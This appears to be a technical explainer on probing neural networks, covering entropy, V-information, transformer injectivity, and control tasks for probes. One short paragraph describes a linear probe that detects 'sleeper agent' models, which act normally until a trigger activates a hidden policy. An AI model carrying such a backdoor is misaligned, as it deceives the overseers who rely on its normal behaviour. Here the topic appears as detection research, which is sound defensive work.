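# Usable information relative to a network's later layers: V-information, probing and what counts as encoded

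## Hidden states, probes and the problem of saying what a network encodes

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network holds partway through a computation. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its internal activations, and trains a small, separate classifier to predict from those activations some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether a photograph shows a lion. If the classifier does well, it is natural to conclude that the network encodes the property.

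A probing classifier's accuracy does not settle whether a network encodes a property. A simple classifier can miss information that the activations contain in a form too complex for it to extract. A powerful classifier can compute the property itself from information that the network carried but never combined. The result therefore depends partly on the classifier, and researchers have disagreed since the late 2010s about how powerful it may be. Much of the disagreement involves information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and a newer version of it for observers with limited computation.

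### A network as a chain of functions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write a network as a sequence of functions, each taking the output of the one before:

h₁ = f₀(x), h₂ = f₁(h₁), and so on up to p(output | x) = f_L(h_L).

Here x is the input, and the last function produces probabilities over possible outputs. Each vector h_ℓ is a hidden state: the activations at layer ℓ for a given input. The functions after it are the later layers. They receive h_ℓ but not x, so they can use only the information about the input that h_ℓ carries. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has one such vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and the later layers take in the vectors at all positions together. Many probes receive only one token's vector, which is less than the later layers receive.

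The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Their probe was a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, and the network stays frozen. They compared probes to thermometers, which take the temperature in many places without changing it. The term has since been used more broadly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to any classifier that predicts a property of the input from activations, including classifiers with nonlinear hidden layers.

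The word "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". A probe that labels it correctly in both sentences from the hidden state at that word alone must be using information about the surrounding words, because the word itself is the same.

### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

Accuracy is a crude score for a probe, since it ignores how confident the probe was. Information theory works with probabilities instead. The entropy of a property Y measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the data:

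H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A binary label has 1 bit of entropy if nouns and verbs are equally common, but only 0.469 bits if nine in ten labels are "noun", because guessing "noun" is then usually right.

Log loss is the matching score for predictions. A predictor that gave probability q to the label that turned out to be true pays −log₂ q bits. Saying "fifty-fifty" costs 1 bit whatever happens. Certainty costs nothing when it is right, while giving the true label a probability of 0.01 costs 6.64 bits. For a predictor that sees no data, the lowest average log loss it can reach is exactly the entropy H(Y). For a predictor that sees the hidden state h and has unlimited computation, the lowest average is the conditional entropy H(Y | h). Mutual information is the difference:

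I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h).

Suppose the label is a fair coin and the hidden state is a single number that matches the label nine times in ten. The best predictor gives probability 0.9 to the label the hidden state indicates. Its log loss is 0.152 bits when it is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, an average of 0.469 bits. Without the hidden state the loss would be 1 bit, so the hidden state carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* covers the general case, a bit sent through a noisy channel.

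If a badly calibrated probe assigns its answers a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it is still right nine times in ten, but its average log loss rises to 0.677 bits. Treating that figure as the conditional entropy would give an information estimate of 0.323 bits, which is too low. The error is always in this direction because a probe's expected log loss can never fall below the conditional entropy, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Entropy minus log loss is therefore a lower bound on mutual information. They trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe reduced the log loss to 0.23, so the hidden states held at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. We can't tell from this measurement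 how much of the remaining 0.23 bits came from real ambiguity and how much from an imperfect probe.

### Why computation cannot add information

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what happens to mutual information when someone computes on data. For any function f,

I(f(h); Y) ≤ I(h; Y).

Each layer of a network is a function of the previous hidden state, so it can preserve or destroy information about a property Y of the input, but it cannot create any. It can even destroy all of it. For example, suppose a hidden state is −1 for nouns and −2 for verbs, and the next step is a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Both values become 0, which loses the full bit that distinguished nouns from verbs.

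Probes, however, often do better in deeper layers. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the error in predicting the image's category fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The pixels contained at least as much information about the category as any later layer did, but in a form that a linear classifier could barely use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph.

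How much do real networks lose along the way? The answer turns on injectivity. A function is injective when different inputs always give different outputs. If the map f from texts X to hidden states h is injective, then an inverse exists that takes each hidden state back to its text, and the data-processing inequality applies in both directions:

I(X; Y) ≥ I(h; Y) ≥ I(f⁻¹(h); Y) = I(X; Y).

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. An injective layer therefore holds exactly as much information about any property Y as the original text did.

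Pimentel and colleagues made this argument for BERT in 2020, assuming that no two sentences share a hidden state. They reasoned that sentences are countable while the space of vectors is vastly larger, so a shared hidden state would be extremely unlikely. That is plausible, but it treats the network as though it assigned vectors to sentences at random. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) replaced the assumption with a theorem for decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it.

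For two different, fixed prompts, the proof uses the squared distance between their final hidden states at the last token, as a function of the network's weights. With smooth components, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first possibility, and such a choice is easy to construct. Randomly drawn starting weights therefore fall outside the set where the distance is zero with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent with step sizes below 1 does not move the weights into that set in any finite number of steps.

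The result covers only prompts up to a fixed length, which form a finite set, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) stresses that this finiteness is crucial. A counterexample can be built by deliberately giving two words the same input vector. The theorem also does not cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Normalization and attention are many-to-one on arbitrary vectors, but *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that the network as a whole can still be one-to-one when its inputs are restricted to real sequences of tokens.

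The theorem also assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round theirs, so the evidence for rounded states is experimental. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided at any layer of the models they tested. The margins in early layers were small, though. In the first layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from hidden states to the network's output probabilities for the next token, so that these probabilities would also identify the whole prompt.

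For an observer with unlimited computation, then, layer 12 contains a word's part of speech if and only if the text does. The same is true of layer 3. It is also true of an untrained network with random weights, because the theorem holds at initialization.

Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing, since missing information cannot explain a probe's failure. Pimentel and colleagues concluded instead that searching hidden states for syntax is nonsensical on this measure, because the result is known in advance. Pimentel and colleagues' view is more convincing when the aim is to learn about a particular network, because a quantity that takes the same value at every layer, before and after training, cannot distinguish a network that has learned grammar from one that has not.

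### Present, readable and used

"The network encodes Y" can mean at least three things. Y is present in a hidden state if the mutual information between them is above zero. Y is readable if some function in a stated family, such as linear classifiers, predicts it from the hidden state. Y is used if the network's output depends on it in the hypothesized way. Much of the confusion in the probing literature comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

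An encrypted message can contain information that its reader cannot extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they are useless to an analyst who cannot break it. To measure what such a limited analyst can use, Xu and colleagues defined V-information, which counts only the information that a given set of prediction functions can extract.

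Injective networks show a milder form of the same gap between what a hidden state contains and what can easily be extracted from it. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at all positions of a layer, by finding the token at each position that reproduces the observed vector. It made no errors on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small and took about 28 seconds per prompt. Their theorem implies that the last token's final hidden state alone determines the whole prompt, but they left an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

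A probe can also decode information that doesn't affect the network's answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example. A binary label Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the final hidden state equals Z. The network turns it into two scores, 0 for the first answer and Z − 2 for the second. The second score is always negative, so the network picks the first answer every time and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the hidden state is right every time. Although Z never changes the chosen answer, the probability of the second answer rises from about 12% to about 27% when Z goes from 0 to 1. Any claim that a network "uses" a variable therefore has to specify which behaviour the variable affects.

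Real networks also show a gap between what probes can decode and what affects behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, probes could tell spatial problems from logical ones throughout the network, while interventions had a localized effect centred on layer 5. There is similar evidence from the brain. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which an object's category was decodable across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object.

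An intervention can also work where a probe finds nothing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, directions that make a language model carry out a task when a researcher adds them to its hidden states. In ten cases the vector steered the model, but the "logit lens", which applies the network's own output layer directly to an intermediate hidden state, failed to recover the task's answer there. A nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units recovered the answer in five of the ten. In the other five, every decoder failed. These results call for some caution, because the decoders were tested on recovering the answer, and the vector may convey only which task to do. Even so, the five recovered cases show how much readability depends on the decoder.

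For some purposes, it is enough that a probe can read the information. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then follow a hidden policy. The detector scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well it separated triggered from normal inputs. A safety monitor of this kind can raise an alarm without establishing what causes the behaviour.

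Explaining the network is harder, and the choice of reader matters most for this goal. If a linear probe fails to recover a property but a deep nonlinear probe succeeds, the hidden state may encode the property in a complicated form, or the probe may have computed it from other features. In the second case, as Barez and colleagues put it, the property is "computable from" the hidden state without being "encoded in" it. This is always a concern because the map from sentences to hidden states is injective, so a strong enough probe with enough data could in principle reconstruct the sentence and parse it from scratch.

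Linear probes avoid that, but the case for using them is strongest at the end of an image classifier, where the network's own last step is a linear classifier. At earlier layers, a stack of nonlinear layers reads the hidden state, with particular weights and a particular amount of computation left to do. Does a network encode a property that only a powerful probe can read? And should the reader be the researcher's probe or the rest of the network?

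## V-information: information for an observer with limited computation

Mutual information compares the best log loss an observer can achieve with and without the data, using any prediction function. Xu and colleagues formalized the idea of "readable" information by restricting the observer to a stated set of prediction functions. They called the resulting quantity V-information.

### The definition

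Write h for the data, which here is usually a hidden state, and Y for the property. A prediction function f takes in either h or a blank input, ∅, and gives a probability to each possible value of Y. So f[h](y) is the probability that f gives to the label y after seeing h, and f[∅](y) is the probability it gives after seeing nothing. A predictive family V is a set of such functions, for example all linear readouts, or everything that a certain language model could compute after further training. The definitions are then:

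H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](Y)]

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

The first line is the V-entropy, the lowest average log loss that the observer can reach without the data. The second is the conditional V-entropy, the lowest it can reach with the data. V-information is the first minus the second. The definitions use an infimum ("inf") because some families only approach their best loss. For example, a linear readout that separates two labels perfectly can always lower its loss by enlarging its weights, but the loss never reaches zero.

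In the earlier example, a hidden state matches a fair-coin label nine times in ten. If the hidden state is one coordinate, c, equal to +1 or −1, and V is the set of linear readouts, then a readout with weight w gives the first label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wc)). The best weight is about 2.2, which makes that probability 0.9 when c is +1 and 0.1 when it is −1. No function of c could predict the label better, so the V-information equals the mutual information, which is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits.

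If V contains only readouts whose weight is at most 1, their most confident prediction is 73%, so the loss rises to 0.596 bits and the V-information falls to 0.404 bits. Researchers often limit a probe's weights to prevent overfitting, and that limit is also part of the definition of V.

### Why the observer must be free to ignore the data

A set of functions V counts as a predictive family if it satisfies a condition called optional ignorance. If some function in V ever outputs the distribution P, then V must also contain a function that outputs P for every input, including the blank one. A linear readout meets this condition because setting the matrix W to zero and b to the logarithms of the desired probabilities makes it output P for every input. Neural networks without frozen weights also meet it, as Frey and Ethayarajh note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). A network whose weights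 are all frozen may be unable to ignore its input.

Without this condition, the formula can give a nonsensical negative value. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, independent of the data, and the observer must use the data to pick a label and give it probability 0.9. The pick is right half the time, with a log loss of 0.152 bits, and wrong half the time, with a loss of 3.32 bits, so the average loss is 1.74 bits. If the same observer can give each label probability 0.5 when it has no data, its loss is then 1 bit, and the formula gives 1 − 1.74 = −0.74 bits of information.

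The error can also go the other way. Suppose nine labels in ten are "noun" and the data are again irrelevant, but the observer can predict "90% noun" only when it has data and must otherwise predict "fifty-fifty". Its loss drops from 1 bit to 0.469 when it receives the data, so the formula gives a value of 0.531 bits for pure noise. Xu and colleagues construct both failures in general form.

With optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, because the observer can always ignore h and predict as it would have without it. It is also zero whenever h and Y are independent, because predictions that use irrelevant data can't beat the best constant prediction.

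### Mutual information and R² as special cases

If V contains every function, V-information is mutual information. The reason is a decomposition of log loss that holds for any predictor f:

average log loss of f = H(Y | h) + average KL divergence from the true probabilities to f's.

The KL divergence is the number of extra bits a predictor needs because it uses its own probabilities instead of the true ones. An unlimited observer can use the true probabilities and needs no extra bits, while an observer limited to the predictors in V needs as many as the best of them does. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls this excess the V-entropy gap. In data compression, the gap is the number of bits a message needs because the compressor's model is limited, as opposed to those it needs because its content is unpredictable.

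Linear regression is another special case. Let Y be a number, and let V contain bell-curve predictions with a fixed variance of ½ and a centre that is a linear function of h plus a constant. The log loss of such a prediction, in nats (natural-log units), is its squared error plus a fixed term. The average loss is therefore the variance of Y plus this term without the data, and the mean squared error of the best linear regression plus the same term with the data. The V-information is the difference between the two, which equals R² times the variance of Y, where R² is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains.

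Because the variance of Y is a factor in the V-information, measuring Y in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the V-information by 10,000. The V-information can also exceed the mutual information. If h and Y are jointly Gaussian, Y has a variance of 100 and the regression explains half of it, the V-information is 50 nats and the mutual information is 0.35 nats. This happens because the fixed width of the bell curve makes the observer's guess without the data far too confident, so almost any relevant data help a great deal. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which measures how much text adds to forecasts of time series, avoids the problem by dividing by the variance to get R².

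Probing mostly deals with categories, where this does not arise. A family with a softmax output and a free constant term can always match the overall label frequencies, so its V-entropy is the ordinary entropy H(Y). V-information then cannot exceed mutual information, and enlarging V never reduces V-information. In general, enlarging V never increases the V-entropy or the conditional V-entropy, but the difference between them, which is the V-information, can rise or fall.

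In Shannon's theory, the entropy of a pair of variables is the entropy of the first plus the entropy of the second given the first. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation of their theory that V-entropies do not generally follow this rule.

### Information that runs in one direction

V-information is written with an arrow because, unlike mutual information, it is not symmetric. The V-information from h to Y can differ from the V-information from Y to h.

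Suppose h is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y records whether h is zero. Since h determines Y, their mutual information is the entropy of Y, 0.918 bits. A linear readout of h extracts none of this information. Its score for "zero" can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as h goes from −1 to 1, but the label is the same at both ends and different in the middle, so the best slope is zero. A linear readout that predicts h from Y extracts all 0.918 bits. It assigns probability 1 to h = 0 when Y indicates zero, and otherwise assigns probability 1/2 to each of −1 and 1, which reduces its loss from 1.585 bits without Y to 0.667 bits with it.

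Cryptography offers much larger asymmetries. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. If V is the set of functions computable in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the primes have a great deal of V-information about the product, but the product has very little about the primes.

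An asymmetric measure is useful when the question has a direction, such as which genes regulate which others. Xu and colleagues tried to infer this from 660 measurements of 20 genes. With cubic polynomials as V, V-information identified the regulatory links better than four standard estimators of mutual information.

### How computation creates usable information

In the example where h is −1, 0 or 1, a ReLU layer can compute max(0, h) and max(0, −h). Their sum is 1 when h is −1 or 1 and 0 when h is 0, so a linear readout of the layer's output can predict Y perfectly. The layer raises the V-information from zero to 0.918 bits, the maximum possible, without changing the mutual information.

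The same is true of encrypted messages. Xu and colleagues take RSA, a widely used cipher, and let V be a set of ordinary language-processing functions. The V-information from the ciphertext to a label such as the message's topic is about zero, while the V-information from the decrypted message is clearly above zero, although both have the same mutual information with the label. Decryption therefore creates usable information, so V-information can violate the data-processing inequality.

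The usual proof of the inequality is that anyone who holds h can compute f(h) and predict from that, so holding f(h) can be no better than holding h. For an observer limited to V, this argument works only if V contains the combined function, f followed by the predictor. The set of linear readouts does not contain a ReLU layer followed by a linear readout, and a set of language-processing functions does not contain one that breaks RSA. When V does contain the combined function, the inequality holds for that f, which becomes important when the observer is the rest of the network.

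Frey and Ethayarajh write that this result violates the data-processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Checklist* that it does not, because computing a feature makes existing information more usable without creating new information. Both agree that mutual information obeys the inequality and that V-information, a different quantity, need not.

Because of this property, V-information can help analyze deterministic systems, where mutual information is often useless. Xu and colleagues generated videos of two digits moving across a screen according to fixed rules. By their analysis, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot show which frames are close together in time. They then used a family of image-prediction networks, PixelCNN++, as V. With V-information, they recovered the order of frames that were fewer than nine steps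 apart. Over longer gaps, V-information became irregular, partly because the networks overfitted.

The error rates Alain and Bengio measured in ResNet-50 fell for the same reason. For a linear observer, the deeper layers had far more V-information about the image's category than the pixels did.

### Estimating V-information from examples

A researcher never has the true distribution of hidden states and labels, only a sample of N examples. The natural estimate finds the lowest average loss on the sample, with and without the data, and subtracts. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on its error. If every log-probability that V can output lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

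|true V-information − estimate| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of V, which measures how flexible V is. If each example is assigned a random sign, +1 or −1, R_N is how closely, on average, the log-probabilities of the best-fitting function in V match those signs. It is small for a rigid family and large for one that can memorize anything. For many families, R_N and the bound's second term both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data makes the bound ten times tighter.

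The bound is conservative. Suppose a probe never gives any label a probability below 1%, which makes B 6.64 bits, and the researcher wants 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.36 bits, more than a third of the entropy of a balanced binary label. Reducing it to 0.036 bits takes a million examples. The first term grows as the observer becomes more powerful. A larger V may be able to use more of the information in the hidden state, but measuring how much takes more data, and for a network that can memorize random labels the bound is nearly useless.

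Even so, this is better than what is available for mutual information in high dimensions. Contrastive predictive coding, a popular estimator, cannot return more than the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. The NWJ estimator has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/N at its optimum, where I is the true mutual information in nats, so the variance is at least about 22,000/N when I is 10 nats.

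The theorem also assumes that the researcher has found the best function in V for the sample. Nobody can guarantee this for neural networks, as both Zhang and colleagues and Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge. Researchers usually train one model with the data and another without, then compare their log losses on fresh examples. If training doesn't find the best function that uses the data, the estimate of V-information is too low. Estimates can even fall slightly below zero, so Zhang and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.01 bits in their tests.

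Their tests look for shortcuts in datasets. In one dataset, SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For T5-base, a Google language model, the full sentence pairs had 0.969 bits of V-information about the answer. When Zhang and colleagues masked every word except those that the two sentences shared, 0.289 bits remained. Shared words alone should be a poor guide to whether one sentence implies another, so a model could do fairly well on this dataset without doing the intended task.

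### Hiding a property from one family

Removing V-information for one family V might leave it in place for another. Xu and colleagues tested this on "fair representations", features of a person's record that are supposed to conceal a sensitive attribute such as gender. The usual method trains two models against each other. One generates the features, and the other, the discriminator, tries to predict the attribute from them. Training pushes the V-information about the attribute towards zero, but only for the discriminator's family.

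They compared three families of predictors. One predicts the sensitive attribute by a weighted vote of the training examples, with nearby examples counting for more. The other two consist of neural networks with two and three layers, respectively. For each family, they trained a set of features to make the attribute hard for that family to predict, then tested every set against all three families. They used the Adult dataset with gender as the sensitive attribute, German credit records with age, and health records with combinations of age and gender.

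An attacker usually did worst against features trained to resist its own family, and better against features trained to resist a different one. In one case, features trained against the weighted vote looked evenly mixed between the groups when plotted, yet a two-layer network could still predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.)

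The pattern did not hold in every case, and three families are a small sample. But one clear leak is enough to show that the attribute was still present, and the same probably applies to probing. A failed linear probe is evidence only about linear readouts, not about what a deeper probe or the network's own later layers could extract.

### Bounded observers in cryptography

Cryptographers had defined information in terms of computing power nearly forty years earlier. Yao (1982) proposed a new theory of information "that can be accessed through a feasible computation". Yao's notion of entropy was based on compression, and measured how short an encoder can make a message if both the encoder and the decoder have to be efficient.

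Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) used a different notion, pseudoentropy, in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*. Two sources of random strings are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. A source has pseudoentropy of at least k bits if it is computationally indistinguishable from some source with k bits of real entropy.

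A pseudorandom generator shows how much entropy and pseudoentropy can differ. It is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string, for example from 128 bits to a million. Applying a function cannot raise entropy, so the long string has at most 128 bits of entropy. But it looks like a million coin flips to any efficient observer, so its pseudoentropy is a million bits. Håstad and colleagues proved that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although most of modern cryptography depends on them.

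*A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013) distinguishes three approaches to entropy for bounded observers, based on compression, unpredictability and indistinguishability. These approaches do not always agree, and *Computational relative entropy* (2025) cites a proof that the definitions of Yao and of Håstad and colleagues can give different values.

V-entropy measures unpredictability, and for short strings, such as the labels in a probing experiment, it is closely linked to indistinguishability. Vadhan (2019) gives the theorem in *Computational Entropy*. Up to negligible errors, the label's pseudoentropy exceeds its real conditional entropy by Δ bits exactly when every efficient algorithm that generates labels from the data has a KL divergence of at least Δ bits from the true distribution. The smallest such divergence is essentially the V-entropy gap, with efficient algorithms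 as V.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines an entropy for observers with a fixed time budget. It proves that an n-bit string from a pseudorandom generator has almost n bits of this entropy for polynomial-time observers. The string contains almost no structure for those observers to learn. The paper measures structure by the length of the program that gives the best overall compression. V-information does not take this length into account.

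### The theory does not choose V

The theory of V-information doesn't specify which V to use. Its optional ignorance condition rules out very little. A family of constant predictors satisfies it, even though, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) observes, no input improves such a family's predictions. The family of all functions also satisfies it, and V-information then equals mutual information, which is the same at every layer of an injective network. The estimation bound is tighter for small families, but only because their V-information is easier to estimate.

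Cryptographers can justify letting V be everything that runs in polynomial time, because a cipher has to withstand any efficient attacker. That choice of V is far too broad for hidden states. A polynomial-time observer could recover the prompt with Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm and then parse the text, so nearly every grammatical property would be readable at every layer.

In some studies, the research question determines which observer to use. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, to find out whether sellers' text had changed now that both people and AI systems read it. They trained a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to predict the choices that another model, GPT-5-mini, made about the products, both with and without the text of the listing. After the release of ChatGPT, the V-information in the listings rose by 0.143 bits,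 more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change. Both results can stand without either being the true amount of information in the listings, because people and AI systems both read them and the question was about each.

The right choice of V is less obvious for a hidden state. The network's later layers are what actually use the state, but most researchers based V on their own probing tools, and they disagreed about whether it should consist of linear readouts or the most powerful networks they could train.

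## Simple probes or powerful probes: the original dispute

Researchers first debated the choice of V as a question of how complex a probe should be. Most of the debate took place in 2019 and 2020 and was about grammar in ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018 that are now mainly of historical interest.

### Why the first probes were linear

Alain and Bengio used linear probes because an image classifier's last step is a linear readout. Training therefore pushes the last hidden state towards a form in which such a readout can separate the categories, and a linear probe at an earlier layer measures how linearly separable they already are there. The training objective does not directly reward linear separability in the earlier layers, so they regarded any that appeared there as a by-product.

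Linear probes also have the practical advantage that fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A researcher can therefore expect to find the best linear readout for the sample, which the estimation theorem for V-information requires.

However, a better linear score at a deeper layer does not prove that the network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the randomly initialized layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

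The argument from the last layer is weaker for grammar, because a language model's last step reads out words, and nothing in its training requires parts of speech to be accessible to a linear classifier. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites Saphra and Lopez (2019) for the more general objection that most networks are not trained to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect it to be.

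A simple probe need not be a linear readout. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. The probe learns a linear map that makes the distances between word vectors match the distances between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. The map's linearity limits how much parsing the probe can learn by itself, but the distance the probe computes is not a linear function of the hidden states.

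### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 17 and "ran" always tag 3. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so there is no reason to expect a language model to encode them. A probe can score well only by identifying the word and memorizing its label.

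They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Part-of-speech tagging used 45 tags, and the random labels had roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. In a second experiment, the probe predicted each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. In the control version, the parent assigned to a given word type was always the word itself, always the first word or always the last word. The probes were trained on about 40,000 sentences of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English, using the hidden states of ELMo's first contextual layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a neural network with one or more nonlinear hidden layers. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words with a single matrix.

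| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Grammatical parent | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical parent | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical parent | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

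On part-of-speech tagging, the MLPs beat the linear probe by only 0.1 percentage points, but they were more than 20 points better at memorizing arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the small gain might come from the MLPs' own capacity. Even the linear probe memorized enough to get 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right.

Most of that capacity was unnecessary. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not consistently help. It lowered the selectivity of the MLP with two hidden layers on parts of speech from 4.2 to 3.4.

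Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged words slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained version of the network, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. On accuracy alone, the second layer looks barely better than random weights. Hewitt and Liang's alternative explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and from the untrained network, so a probe can look up each word's usual tag. The second layer makes the lookup harder, and a probe that still scores 96.6% there must be relying more on something else the layer provides.

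Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Control tasks are still useful for catching mistakes. In one experiment in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, researchers used nonlinear probes to try to recover an object's colour from the hidden states of six language models. For Llama Base, the right answer was among the probe's top ten in 82.4% of cases, but the control probe reached 88.2%. The control did as well as the real probe or better in all six models, so the researchers rejected all six apparent successes.

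Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison of probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in six languages. Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs on average, even though the MLPs had only 64 hidden units. For inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. For lexemes, the dictionary forms of words ("walk" for "walked"), selectivity was close to zero at every depth.

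Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy on lexemes in early layers. A simpler reason to expect low selectivity here is that a word's written form almost entirely determines both its lexeme and its random control label. Both tasks amount to recognizing a word and recalling an answer, so a probe that can do one can probably do the other, whatever the network has learned. Inflection is different because many words share the same endings. Selectivity measures how much easier a property is to learn than an arbitrary list of words, and some properties that a network encodes may be very much like such a list.

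### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the worry behind control tasks, that a complex probe might "just learn the task". They argued that if probing aims to measure how much information a hidden state holds about a property, the quantity to estimate is mutual information. A probe with a lower log loss gives a tighter lower bound on mutual information, so the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that learns the task isn't a problem, because it can predict the labels of new examples only from information in the hidden state.

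They also objected to penalizing memorization, which is part of knowing a language, since nobody can derive the meaning of "dog" from a rule. Memorization is the only way to do well on a control task. The ideal probe for it has no learned parameters and simply looks up each word's label in the training data, guessing the most common label for new words. If 5% of the test words are new and the guess is right for a fifth of those, this lookup scores 96%. Control tasks also differ from the real task because they remove ambiguity. For example, "love" must have the same label as a noun and as a verb.

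Hewitt and Liang had cited certain errors as evidence that selective probes are more faithful. Their MLP often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals, and the linear probe did so less often. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate clues about plurals and names that the network had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead. Its advantage was only 0.1 percentage points, which is weak support for that conclusion, and Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the errors was only a hypothesis.

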